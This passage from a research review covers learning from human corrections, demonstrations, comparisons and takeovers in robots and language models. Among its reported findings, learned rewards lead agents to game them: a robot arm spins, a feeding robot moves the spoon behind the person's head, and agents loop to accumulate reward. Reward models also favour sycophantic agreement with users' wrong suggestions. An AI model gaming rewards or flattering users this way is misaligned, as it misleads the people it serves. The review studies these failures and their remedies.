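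Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list, since extra options tend to make it underconfident but rarely reverse what it learns. They did not test this as a remedy, and the fourth row shows that it still has a drawback when the person overlooks the best option. If she does something that isn't on the list, the robot can easily detect that the list is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

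### When one correction becomes a general rule

The robot also has to decide where else a correction applies. Stephan and colleagues gave an early, clear measurement of how often language models get this wrong. They collected 100 pieces of feedback, each meant for some situations and not others, like the request for no emojis in emails to the boss. For each one they used three sets of prompts:

- In-scope prompts, where the feedback applies. If a user wants bare code in answer to specific Python questions, one such prompt asks for a basic queue in Python.
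- Near-scope prompts, which look related but call for no change, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
- Out-of-scope prompts, which have nothing to do with the feedback, such as when the Haitian revolution began.

Another model, GPT-4, wrote the first two sets, and the third came from an existing collection. The model being trained answered every prompt in its usual way. It then revised its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. The training objective was

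L = L_pref(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_copy(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · L_copy(near-scope).

The first term rewards the model for making the revised answer more likely relative to the original one. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, reward it for still giving its original answers wherever the feedback doesn't apply.

The researchers compared each method's answers with those of the unchanged model. In the first results column, a score of 1 would mean that every in-scope answer followed the feedback much better than before. The second column shows how much behaviour changed on the other two sets, where it should not have changed at all.

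| Method | Follows the feedback where it applies | Changes behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Training on all three sets | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Compared with prompting, training on all three sets lowered the second score by 0.35, or about 70%, although Stephan and colleagues give the reduction as 30%. The trained model also followed the feedback somewhat less where it applied. Asking the model to reason first also limited the spread, but it made the model much less likely to follow the feedback where it applied.

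Robots can benefit from similar contrasts. In another test by Ngui and colleagues, a robot arm had to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers gave it examples of moving away from the laptop with an open cup, and an equal number of examples with a closed cup, which they labelled "no preference". Two of their models learned almost perfectly that the arm didn't need to avoid the laptop when the cup was closed. An older method that ignored whether the cup was open learned to avoid the laptop in both cases.

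Newer studies of language models mostly concern preferences that a system saves from one conversation and uses in later ones, which can make errors last longer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that poor memories pass on mistakes and that old memories can mislead when circumstances change. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether models bring up personal information where it doesn't belong. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without a memory and 42.1 with one. A reminder to be selective raised the lower score to 59.6, while having the model criticise its own answer raised it only to 46.8.

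Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) found in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* that models can usually tell where a preference applies, even when they go on to misapply it. When they asked Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, only whether each stored preference suited the situation, it correctly rejected 99% of those that didn't. When they asked it to write the answer, those same preferences appeared so strongly that a judge rated the leakage 9.44 out of 10.

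The researchers traced the problem to the model's decision. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards applying a preference:

score = log P(apply) − log P(suppress).

Adding an instruction to write an answer afterwards raised this score, whether or not the preference was suitable. The scores still separated suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before. Suppose a suitable preference scores 3 and an unsuitable one −1, and the instruction adds 2 to both. They now score 5 and 1, so the model applies both, even though the gap between them is still 4.

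This suggests that simply subtracting the shift could help. Jang and colleagues estimated it on separate examples and subtracted it, which reduced the leakage and largely preserved the wanted preferences. Longer reasoning did not help in the model where they tested it. Their result is also a reason to doubt that more examples of where a preference applies would be enough for these models, since the information was already there.

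Another approach is to sort the feedback before storing it. A user's comment on a draft may ask for both shorter sentences and a different client's name, and only the first request is worth storing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Keep*, trained small language models to split such comments into separate rules and decide which to keep. One part of the training reward halved for every one-off detail that a model stored.

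The method had the best average score on five writing tasks, but it beat the strongest alternative by only 1.1 to 1.6 points. Without training, models given the same sorting procedure did not reliably beat models that stored nothing. The feedback was artificial, and real users may mix lasting and passing requests less neatly.

Models can also apply a correction too narrowly. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models often failed to extend a stated preference to a new situation where the same reason applied. Reminding them of the user's preferences helped. A method that only stops models from applying corrections too broadly could make this failure worse.

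A teacher may want a correction to generalize widely. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns corrections into small programs and checks them before use. The researchers simulated an expert's corrections for half of a set of clinical trials. On the other half, the share of values the system worked out correctly rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. A rule for calculating a value from a table probably has a clearer scope than a preference about emojis, and the system could test each rule against known answers.

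### Saying what to do and saying what matters

How far a correction should spread also depends on how the teacher phrases it. "Go left here" is an instruction. "I don't want anything near the vase" is a description of what she values. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared the two formally. They assume that a helpful speaker chooses words according to how many decisions the listener will make with them:

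U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future.

H is the number of decisions, including the present one. U_present is the reward the listener can expect now, and U_future is the average reward in situations the speaker can't yet see.

Suppose the instruction "go left here" scores 10 on the current trip but an average of 0 on later trips, because it doesn't help elsewhere. Describing the teacher's concern about the vase scores 8 now, since the robot has to work out the route itself, and 6 later. The instruction is better for a single trip, but over two trips the description is better, averaging 7 per trip compared with 5.

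Sumers and colleagues found the same switch in a simulated game about picking mushrooms, where colour and pattern determined a mushroom's value. They then asked 99 people to advise tourists who were about to visit a patch that the adviser could see. Some tourists would go on to visit one or three other patches. People could give an instruction, by recommending a particular mushroom, or a description, by stating the value of a feature such as spots. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting only one patch and descriptions for those visiting more.

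A listener can use this habit to judge how widely to apply what it hears. An instruction suggests the speaker had only the present case in mind, while a description suggests she was thinking further ahead. The researchers built a listener that estimated H and the speaker's values together. Using what people had said, it averaged 0.94 in later patches, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took their words literally. Two listeners that each assumed a fixed H averaged 0.83 and 0.91. Most of the improvement came from better use of instructions.

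People in this experiment chose their advice from menus, and the listener already knew what every word meant. An owner talking to a robot is less precise, and may say "go left here" when she means "keep away from the vase" because it is quicker. If the robot infers from her wording that the advice applies only here, she will have to repeat it in the hall.

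## What wrong lessons do demonstrations and comparisons invite?

An owner who is tired of repeating her advice can carry the tray herself, or watch two runs and pick the better one. She doesn't have to explain anything, but the robot has to work out which details of a run she cared about. Some details will match her choices almost perfectly even though they weren't the reason for them.

### Copying a cue that accompanies the right action

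The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, in which the agent learns to predict the teacher's action from what it observes at each moment. This procedure does not distinguish what causes an action from what merely accompanies it.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example. One learner sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Another sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well in training, but the first drives worse despite having more information, because it learns to brake when the light is on, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians.

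Such a rule can survive training because it makes few errors on recorded driving. Suppose a recording covers 1,000 moments and includes ten stops, each with ten moments of braking, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" misses the first moment of each stop and brakes for one moment too long at the end. With 20 errors, it is 98% accurate, and it will do about as well on any similar recording of the same driver. But once the learner is driving, the light comes on only if the learner brakes, and the learner brakes only if the light is on, so it never stops.

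De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to what the learner could observe, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen. Learners without this addition approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while learners with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the learner that saw the symbol predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but played worse.

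Their evidence from driving comes from an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019) in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving the learner the car's past positions lowered its error score on held-out demonstrations from 0.99 to 0.83. But when the learner drove, average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5 and interventions from 1.3 to 2.9, though the collision counts varied widely. A likely reason is that past positions reveal what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

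### Finding out which cue matters

Each of n features either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible explanations of the expert's behavior. As a repair, de Haan and colleagues propose training a single network on all of them, hiding a random set of features each time and marking which ones the network can use. This produces one policy for each explanation, and the agent still has to find the right one.

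The agent can choose among the policies by asking the expert about situations in which they disagree most. In the car example, one such situation is a pedestrian stepping out while the brake light is off. Or the agent can try the policies and compare their total scores, gradually favouring the features that appear in the successful policies.

After only tens of runs on the two control tasks, trying out policies identified the correct features and performed nearly as well as a learner without the misleading cue. Asking the expert questions also helped, and it took far fewer answers than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels situations that the learner's own actions lead to. In the Atari games, trying out policies worked well but asking the expert questions did not.

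Both repairs add work, because somebody has to answer the questions or score the runs, and a household robot has no ready-made score. The method also needs observations that divide into separate features. When the researchers scrambled the features of one control task, the score after expert questions fell from −140 to −165. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid consulting the expert by varying the agent's starting situation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that really influenced the expert, but they tested it only on two simple control systems.

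### What the demonstration leaves out

All these repairs supply information that the demonstrations lacked. In the driving recording, the moments when the driver starts to brake matter most, but they make up 1% of the data and ordinary training gives them no extra weight. If the driver marked those ten moments as important, the light rule would be wrong about every moment she marked.

Demonstrations show only good behaviour, so they don't show what the teacher was avoiding. A careful driver's recording contains no collisions, and de Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations a learner could get into.

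Relying on the wrong cue is still a problem in the large robot models of 2026, which take camera images and written instructions as input. According to *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), they can carry out familiar tasks even when the instruction is missing or has changed, because the scene alone is enough to trigger the behaviour. One reason, according to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), is that a background texture can be easier to learn than an object's shape, so a robot may rely on the texture even if the shape is the better guide. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that more data helps only when it adds the relevant variation. A thousand more recordings of the same object against the same texture would therefore not fix the problem.

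### One verdict for every difference

A comparison doesn't show which difference between the runs led the owner to choose one over the other. If a slow run along the wall is one unit better on speed and one unit better on route than a fast run past the vase, the probability that the owner chooses it depends only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all fit equally well. The learner has to do the credit assignment itself, by finding other comparisons in which speed and route vary separately.

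Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether a large number of comparisons solves this. They used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get runs of varying quality, they mixed an expert's actions with random ones. They compared every pair of 324 runs, 52,326 pairs in all, and used the true reward to judge which run was better, so no comparison was wrong. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from these comparisons, then trained a new agent on that reward.

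| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success of agent trained on learned reward | Success of agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the bad behaviour than to the behaviour of the agent trained on the true reward, which Tien and colleagues call reward misidentification. Poor training of the agents therefore doesn't explain the gap. In the CoinRun failure, by contrast, the reward was correct and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

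The feeding task shows how a reward can be accurate on the runs it was learned from and still be wrong. Nearly all the runs approached the mouth from the front. If positions are measured in centimetres from the mouth, a spoon 30 cm in front is at −30, one at the mouth is at 0 and one 20 cm behind it is at +20. The true reward includes a penalty for distance in either direction, so the best position is 0. But the network learned roughly that higher numbers are better, which ranks −30, −10 and 0 in the right order but puts +20 above all of them, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

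Held-out comparisons rarely reveal such a fault, because they come from the same kind of runs as the training comparisons. Training then pushes the agent toward whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour nobody has compared. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the original runs. The trained arm folded up and spun much faster than it had in any of those runs.

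### Irrelevant features, errors and missing information

The reward network for the reaching task received 13 numbers as input, but only five affected the true reward. The other eight, such as joint angles and speeds, were distractors. The trained agent performed better as the researchers removed more of them. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the distance to the mouth, which did affect the true reward. A designer can therefore remove every irrelevant input and still end up with the wrong reward.

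Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate for feeding from 6% to 60%, but for scratching only from 0% to 1%. Scratching improved greatly once the researchers gave the network a feature indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The network's other inputs already contained enough information to compute this feature, but the network had not learned to combine them.

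When a simulated teacher mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, the agent behaved far worse than it did with a perfect teacher, even though accuracy on held-out comparisons was at least as high.

Missing information can be just as harmful. In one version of the feeding task, the learned reward led to 97% success. When the researchers hid the state of the food from the network, success fell to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the robot needed this information only to learn what the teacher wanted.

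These failures can sometimes be avoided. With enough comparisons, the network learned to rank good running above bad for a simulated robot whose reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. Tien and colleagues collected most of their comparisons before training the agent, but they suggest collecting new ones as it learns. A teacher who saw the spinning arm could then reject it. When they tried penalizing the agent for straying from the original runs, its behaviour got worse.

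### Do people compare total reward or good decisions?

The learner can also misread a comparison by being wrong about what the teacher compared. Most methods, including the one Tien and colleagues used, assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argues that people respond more to how close the agent came to making the best decisions. It measures this by regret, the reward lost through poor decisions during the clip. If actions have predictable results,

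regret = V\*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the reward that the best behaviour would collect from a given situation onwards. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)).

Suppose the robot is five steps from the dining table and each step gives a reward of −1. In clip A it takes two steps towards the table, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2. Clip A ends three steps from the table, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

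If the owner compares total reward, she is equally likely to pick either clip. If she compares regret, she picks A with 98% probability. A robot that assumes she compares total reward has to explain her choice some other way, perhaps by concluding that she likes it to be on the floor near the table.

The readings can also favour opposite clips. In an example from the same paper, one car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but the second shows better driving.

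The researchers tested which reading fits people better by teaching participants the rewards in a delivery game and collecting 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Learning with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often when the sets of choices were small. Both models led to near-optimal behaviour with large sets, although the researchers had collected some of the choices specifically to help the total-reward model.

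Regret also avoids the ambiguity described earlier, in which two rewards favour different behaviour but produce the same result in every comparison of total reward. For example, a penalty of 1 per step and a gain of 1 per step produce the same comparisons between clips of equal length, but the penalty encourages the robot to hurry to the table and the gain encourages it never to arrive.

### When the teacher's expectations are wrong

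The regret model assumes that the teacher can recognise the best behaviour. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object that people often can't, and that this is one reason to build AI systems. Suppose the owner thinks a side door to the dining room is open, but someone has locked it. She prefers a clip in which the robot heads for that door. If the robot knows the door is locked and assumes she knows too, it will conclude that she values something near the door.

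Their alternative adds the reward in the clip to the reward the person expects afterwards, even if that expectation is wrong. The robot can then attribute her choice to a mistaken expectation. They prove that, under two assumptions about how a person's choices relate to her goals, this method recovers a reward that matches what she wants. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another compromise, in which the person only needs to understand how the agent she is watching will continue.

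In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens when a learner makes the usual assumption that people compare total reward, but people actually compare regret. The learner learns roughly how far each action falls short of the best one, so the best action in any situation should score 0 and the others less. An agent that treats the exact scores as rewards still behaves optimally.

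Small errors can change this. If a step towards the table gains more reward than a step back loses, the robot can accumulate reward by looping back and forth, as it did when it treated praise as reward. Treating the numbers as rewards gave a different result from picking the highest-scoring action in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which approach would do better from whether the best such loop gained or lost reward and whether the task was one the agent should finish. The mistake was usually harmless in these small worlds, but the researchers warn designers not to rely on that.

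People can also learn to compare clips in the way an algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed participants either the total reward or the regret of each clip, and their choices shifted towards whichever measure they saw. Training people to use one of the measures also worked. Training in total reward still affected their choices in a different game, but training in regret did not, possibly because it had tired them. Which measure better describes people's choices therefore depends partly on how the designer asks for the comparison.

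The difference between the two readings matters less for most language-model training, where people compare single answers to the same prompt. Each answer counts as one action, and Knox and colleagues show that the same calculation is consistent with either reading. The difference would matter more if people compared whole conversations or long stretches of an agent's work.

### Length and style in language models

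Language-model training often uses a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to score answers. If people prefer longer answers because those answers tend to be more complete, their choices reflect both length and completeness, and the reward model may learn to reward length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists similar problems with paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

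Recent reward models still have such biases, though length no longer always raises the score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. For each of a set of school maths problems, they generated a wrong answer (184 words on average), a short correct answer (171) and a padded correct answer (477). An older model chose short correct answers over wrong ones no more often than chance, but it chose padded correct answers at a high rate. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

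Other cues also affected the scores. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement with the user above the correct answer in 24 to 63% of cases, though they got all of these questions right without the suggestion.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases with a simple method. They took the average difference between a model's internal representations of padded and short answers, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. The same method worked for expressions of uncertainty and, in some models, for the order of answer options, with little loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It did not work for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.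 This bias therefore seems to share its internal signal with something useful.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five other reward models on pairs of answers from a public collection of human votes. They used only pairs in which style conflicted with people's preference. The models agreed with people on 20 to 51% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. Editing each model's final layer raised average agreement from 33% to 51%, still no better than guessing. Because the test contains only conflicts, it shows how strongly style can mislead these models but not how often it does in ordinary use.

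The bias also affects the language models that people use. When Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with an edited reward model, the models' answers were less wordy and sycophantic than those of models trained with the original, and about as good. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy alone may not predict such effects, so language models have a gap similar to the one that Tien and colleagues measured in robots. Fein, Liu and their colleagues tested only open reward models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the leading labs' own reward models may have different biases.

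## When a teacher takes over, does the timing or the correction teach more?

If a robot is heading for a vase, its owner can take control, steer it around the vase and let go. The moment she takes over marks when the robot's driving stopped being acceptable, and her steering shows what it should have done from there. An agent can learn from the timing or the steering alone, so researchers can compare the two using the same kind of feedback.

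The timing and the correction both tend to be informative. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) observes that people usually step in when a robot has trouble entering a difficult stretch of a task, and return control once it is through. A takeover therefore shows where the difficulty lies and how to get past it.

### Copying what the teacher did

The older methods use only the correction. They address a weakness of behavioural cloning, which trains an agent on recorded demonstrations. Once the agent makes a mistake, it reaches situations the teacher never visited, where it is more likely to make another.

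Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step and never returns to it. On average, it spends 0.53 steps off the path in a 10-step task and 1.97 steps, nearly four times as many, in a 20-step task. If it always returned after one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, teaches the agent how to recover from its mistakes. The agent runs its own policy, and the teacher says what she would have done in each situation the agent reached. The agent then trains a new policy on all her answers so far and repeats the process. With this method, the error grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

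This is hard for the teacher. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Expert Intervention Learning* that she has to label situations a competent driver would never get into. Because the agent is driving, she also can't feel the effect of her own steering, so she tends to respond late and then overcorrect.

Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) in 2019. It lets the teacher watch the agent and take control whenever she likes. The agent trains on the actions she took while in control and discards the rest of the run, so her timing determines only which actions it copies.

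### Learning from the moment she stepped in

A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies her learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to stay out of such situations. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Its method therefore learns from the teacher's decision to step in.

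The robot acts while the teacher watches, and she can take over for a few steps at any time. The step just before each takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The robot stores all the steps, including the teacher's, and trains on them with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It then tries again with its new policy. Since only takeovers lower its reward, it learns to behave in ways that don't lead to them.

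The penalty also affects earlier steps. Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so an action that always leads to the penalised step ten steps later has a value of −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90. A robot can therefore learn to turn away from the vase early even if its owner always grabs the robot late, provided it sometimes turns early by itself and she then leaves it alone.

The training data still includes the teacher's actions, so this isn't a pure test of marking important moments. The robot can learn from those actions what happens after a takeover, but the method doesn't require it to copy them.

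Most of the teachers were simulated, and each simulated teacher had two separate parts. One part chose the actions during a takeover, and the researchers trained it to different levels of skill. The other part estimated how good each action was. If the teacher's action was estimated to be clearly better than the robot's, the teacher took over with a probability of 95%. Otherwise, the probability was 5%.

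The table shows results for a robot hand turning a pen to a target position, a two-legged walker, and a hopping robot. A score of 100 matches a reference expert's performance, and the first column gives the teacher's score.

| Task and teacher's level | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 | 36 |
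| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

On the pen task, RLIF had a modest lead with a good teacher, but with a poor one it scored more than twice as much as HG-DAgger and about seven times as much as DAgger. Behavioural cloning without takeovers scored 54 on this task, so copying the weakest teacher's corrections was worse than having none.

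Random timing removed most of RLIF's advantage with weak teachers on the pen and walking tasks. On the hopping task, though, RLIF with random timing still scored 75 when the teacher was at 15%. Some of the skill there must have come from something other than well-timed takeovers, perhaps the 50 expert runs the learner started with.

Timing mattered much less when the teacher for the walking task was excellent. RLIF did almost as well with random takeovers, and HG-DAgger scored 113, the highest result for that teacher, when the teacher took over at random and controlled about 85% of the steps. A learner that sees enough of an excellent teacher's actions can do well by copying them, regardless of why the teacher took over.

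### A teacher who judges better than she acts

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far RLIF can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_teacher) + δε/(1 − γ).

V\* is the value of the best policy, V_teacher is the value of the policy the teacher follows when she takes over, and V_judge is the value of the policy she judges the robot against. The last term accounts for mistakes she lets pass. It grows with δ, which is how much worse an action must be before she steps in, and with ε, which measures how often the learned policy differs from the two she uses. For DAgger, the first term is V\* − V_teacher.

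Suppose the best policy is worth 100, and the teacher judges by a policy worth 95 but acts by one worth 60. The first term is then 5 for RLIF and 40 for DAgger. If she judged no better than she acted, it would be 40 for both. These are worst-case limits, so they don't show that DAgger would do that badly. The proof also assumes that the teacher wouldn't take over from an agent that acted as she does, so it doesn't cover teachers who act badly enough to prompt their own takeovers.

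The advantage therefore depends on the teacher recognising errors better than she corrects them. The researchers tested this on the walking task by varying the teacher's judgement and her actions separately, and found that good judgement mattered more for this method. A teacher who acted at the 20% level but judged at the 110% level produced a score of 103. One who acted at 110% but judged at only 10% produced 79, with results that varied widely between training runs. When both were poor, the score was 34.

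Many people can see that a robot arm is about to miss a hole, even if they couldn't insert the peg by remote control. But someone new to a task may be as bad at judging it as at doing it. Takeovers also stop being informative once the robot is as good as the teacher. Under the rule in these simulations, a robot that copied a weak teacher exactly would rarely be interrupted, because the teacher's action would never look better than its own.

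Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF on a real robot arm, supervised by a person who took control by touching a 3D mouse and gave it back by letting go. The robot started from five imperfect demonstrations of each task and worked from camera images. In one task, it had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, it succeeded in all 20 test attempts. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and it succeeded in 95% of attempts after seven rounds. A real person's timing can therefore be good enough for the method to work, though the researchers didn't repeat these tasks with randomly timed takeovers to see how much the timing contributed.

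### What the robot learns before and after a takeover

Spencer and colleagues had already combined timing with copying in a method called Expert Intervention Learning, or EIL, which they first described in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). It learns a cost for each action in each situation, and sorts the steps of a run by when the teacher took over:

- Steps well before a takeover are good enough, so their cost should be below a threshold.
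- Steps just before a takeover are bad, so their cost should be above the threshold.
- During the takeover, the teacher's action should cost less than any alternative.

HG-DAgger uses only the last of these rules. Spencer and colleagues show that an agent trained this way can copy every recovery perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require one.

They tested this with a one-tenth-scale self-driving car that had to take a sharp corner. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. The car learned to avoid collisions after 223 steps of human driving with HG-DAgger and 311 with EIL. With behavioural cloning, it still had not learned to after 1,680. But the HG-DAgger car had mostly copied a person swerving away from a wall, and it weaved from side to side, with steering about 60% jerkier than the EIL car's.

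In simulation, the researchers also varied how readily the teacher stepped in. An eager teacher prevented mistakes the car could have learned from and had to do more of the driving. A very patient teacher gave the car too little to learn from. In a third experiment, based on a racing game, the teacher judged similar scenes inconsistently, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early.

### When the teacher steps in too late

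EIL assumes the steps before the labelled stretch were fine. If the owner is looking at her phone while the robot drifts towards the vase, the robot may count most of the drift as approved behaviour. If she then pulls it clear at the last moment, she shows it how to escape a near-crash but not how to avoid drifting.

Such delays are probably common. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note that teachers get distracted, may not see small errors until they add up, and give a robot more time to correct itself as they come to trust it. They trained a simulated humanoid robot with HG-DAgger on equally large sets of corrections. The average reward was 4,165 when the simulated teacher stepped in promptly, 3,714 with a medium delay and 3,343 with a long one.

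Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Intervention or LfDI, assumes that the teacher keeps an approximate running total of the robot's errors over a recent stretch of behaviour. She takes over when

c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_w, a_w) > α,

where c is the cost she assigns to each step, w is the length of the stretch and α is how much she will tolerate. If each step of drifting costs 1, an attentive teacher with an α of 3 takes over on the fourth step, while a distracted one with an α of 20 waits until the twenty-first.

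The robot doesn't know these costs, but it can infer them by comparing stretches. If a teacher with an α of 3 took over during one stretch, its cost must have been above 3. If a teacher with an α of 2 let another stretch continue, its cost was at most 2, so the first stretch was worse. If α had been 5 for the second stretch, the robot could not have told which was worse. For each pair it can rank, the robot adjusts its estimated costs with the usual formula for comparisons, although the teacher never compared anything. Harmless actions appear in both kinds of stretch, while drifting appears mostly in those that end in a takeover. With enough pairs, the robot can therefore work out which part of a long stretch led to the takeover.

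The teacher's actions are a second source of information about cost. The researchers add random changes to these actions and train the robot to assign each altered action a cost equal to the size of the change. The final policy copies the teacher wherever she was in control and avoids costly actions everywhere, including during the early drift that she never corrected.

People supervised the training in three driving simulations. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

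| Setting | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Left turn at a junction | 40% | 45% | 44% |

The gain was much larger on the motorway, where the researchers had collected over 2,200 takeovers, than in the other settings, where they had at most about 1,000. At the junction, LfDI crashed less often than HG-DAgger but completed the turn about equally often. EIL did badly on the motorway because its simple rule made risky driving look safe. The researchers also tried labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, but this also failed because many of those steps were harmless.

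LfDI requires an estimate of how late each takeover was. Zhu and colleagues asked the human teachers to rate this from 1, for a takeover after a minor mistake, to 4, for one that came too late to prevent a crash. When they replaced these ratings with the delay they had asked the teachers to aim for, the motorway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. That was still lower than HG-DAgger's, but an owner who was looking at her phone may not know how long the robot had been drifting.

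Timing alone wasn't enough in this method. When the researchers removed the costs based on the teacher's actions and learned costs only by comparing stretches of driving, the car failed in 99% of its motorway runs. They didn't test RLIF, which can also trace a late penalty back to earlier steps, so their results show that lateness harms HG-DAgger and EIL, but not whether it would harm RLIF as much.

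### When the robot decides when to ask

Timing determines which corrections a robot gets, even if the robot ignores timing as a sign of what went wrong. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with robots that ask the teacher to take over. If the robot asks too early, the teacher spends most of her effort showing it things it can already do. If it asks too late, she starts from a bad position and may never show the approach it needed to learn.

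The researchers measured the effect of timing in a simulated drawer task in which the robot struggled with an unfamiliar grasp. They set the moment of takeover in advance and kept the total number of expert actions the same. After training, the robot succeeded 42% of the time if the expert took over at the start and 78% if she took over at step 80. The robot learned by copying her actions in both cases, so better timing made the corrections themselves more useful.

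TimelyDAgger tries to find the right moment to request an expert's help automatically. It monitors signals inside the robot's control network and requests help when they differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. It then checks the expert's first few actions. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so the robot will request help sooner next time. If the robot would have done much the same as the expert, it will wait longer.

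Zhao and colleagues compared TimelyDAgger with three alternatives in 15 combinations of task and robot model, and it had the highest success rate in 13. One alternative was meant to represent a human supervisor, but it was a program that stepped in after a predefined failure, so the comparison is little evidence of how TimelyDAgger would do against an attentive person. TimelyDAgger also did best when a real robot had to plug in a cable at an unfamiliar position, although those results come from selected sequences of 30 trials.

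### Adding an alternative to a verdict

A teacher who takes over marks a moment and corrects it at the same time. If she gives feedback by voice or keyboard instead, she can mark the moment without correcting it, so researchers can measure how much the correction adds.

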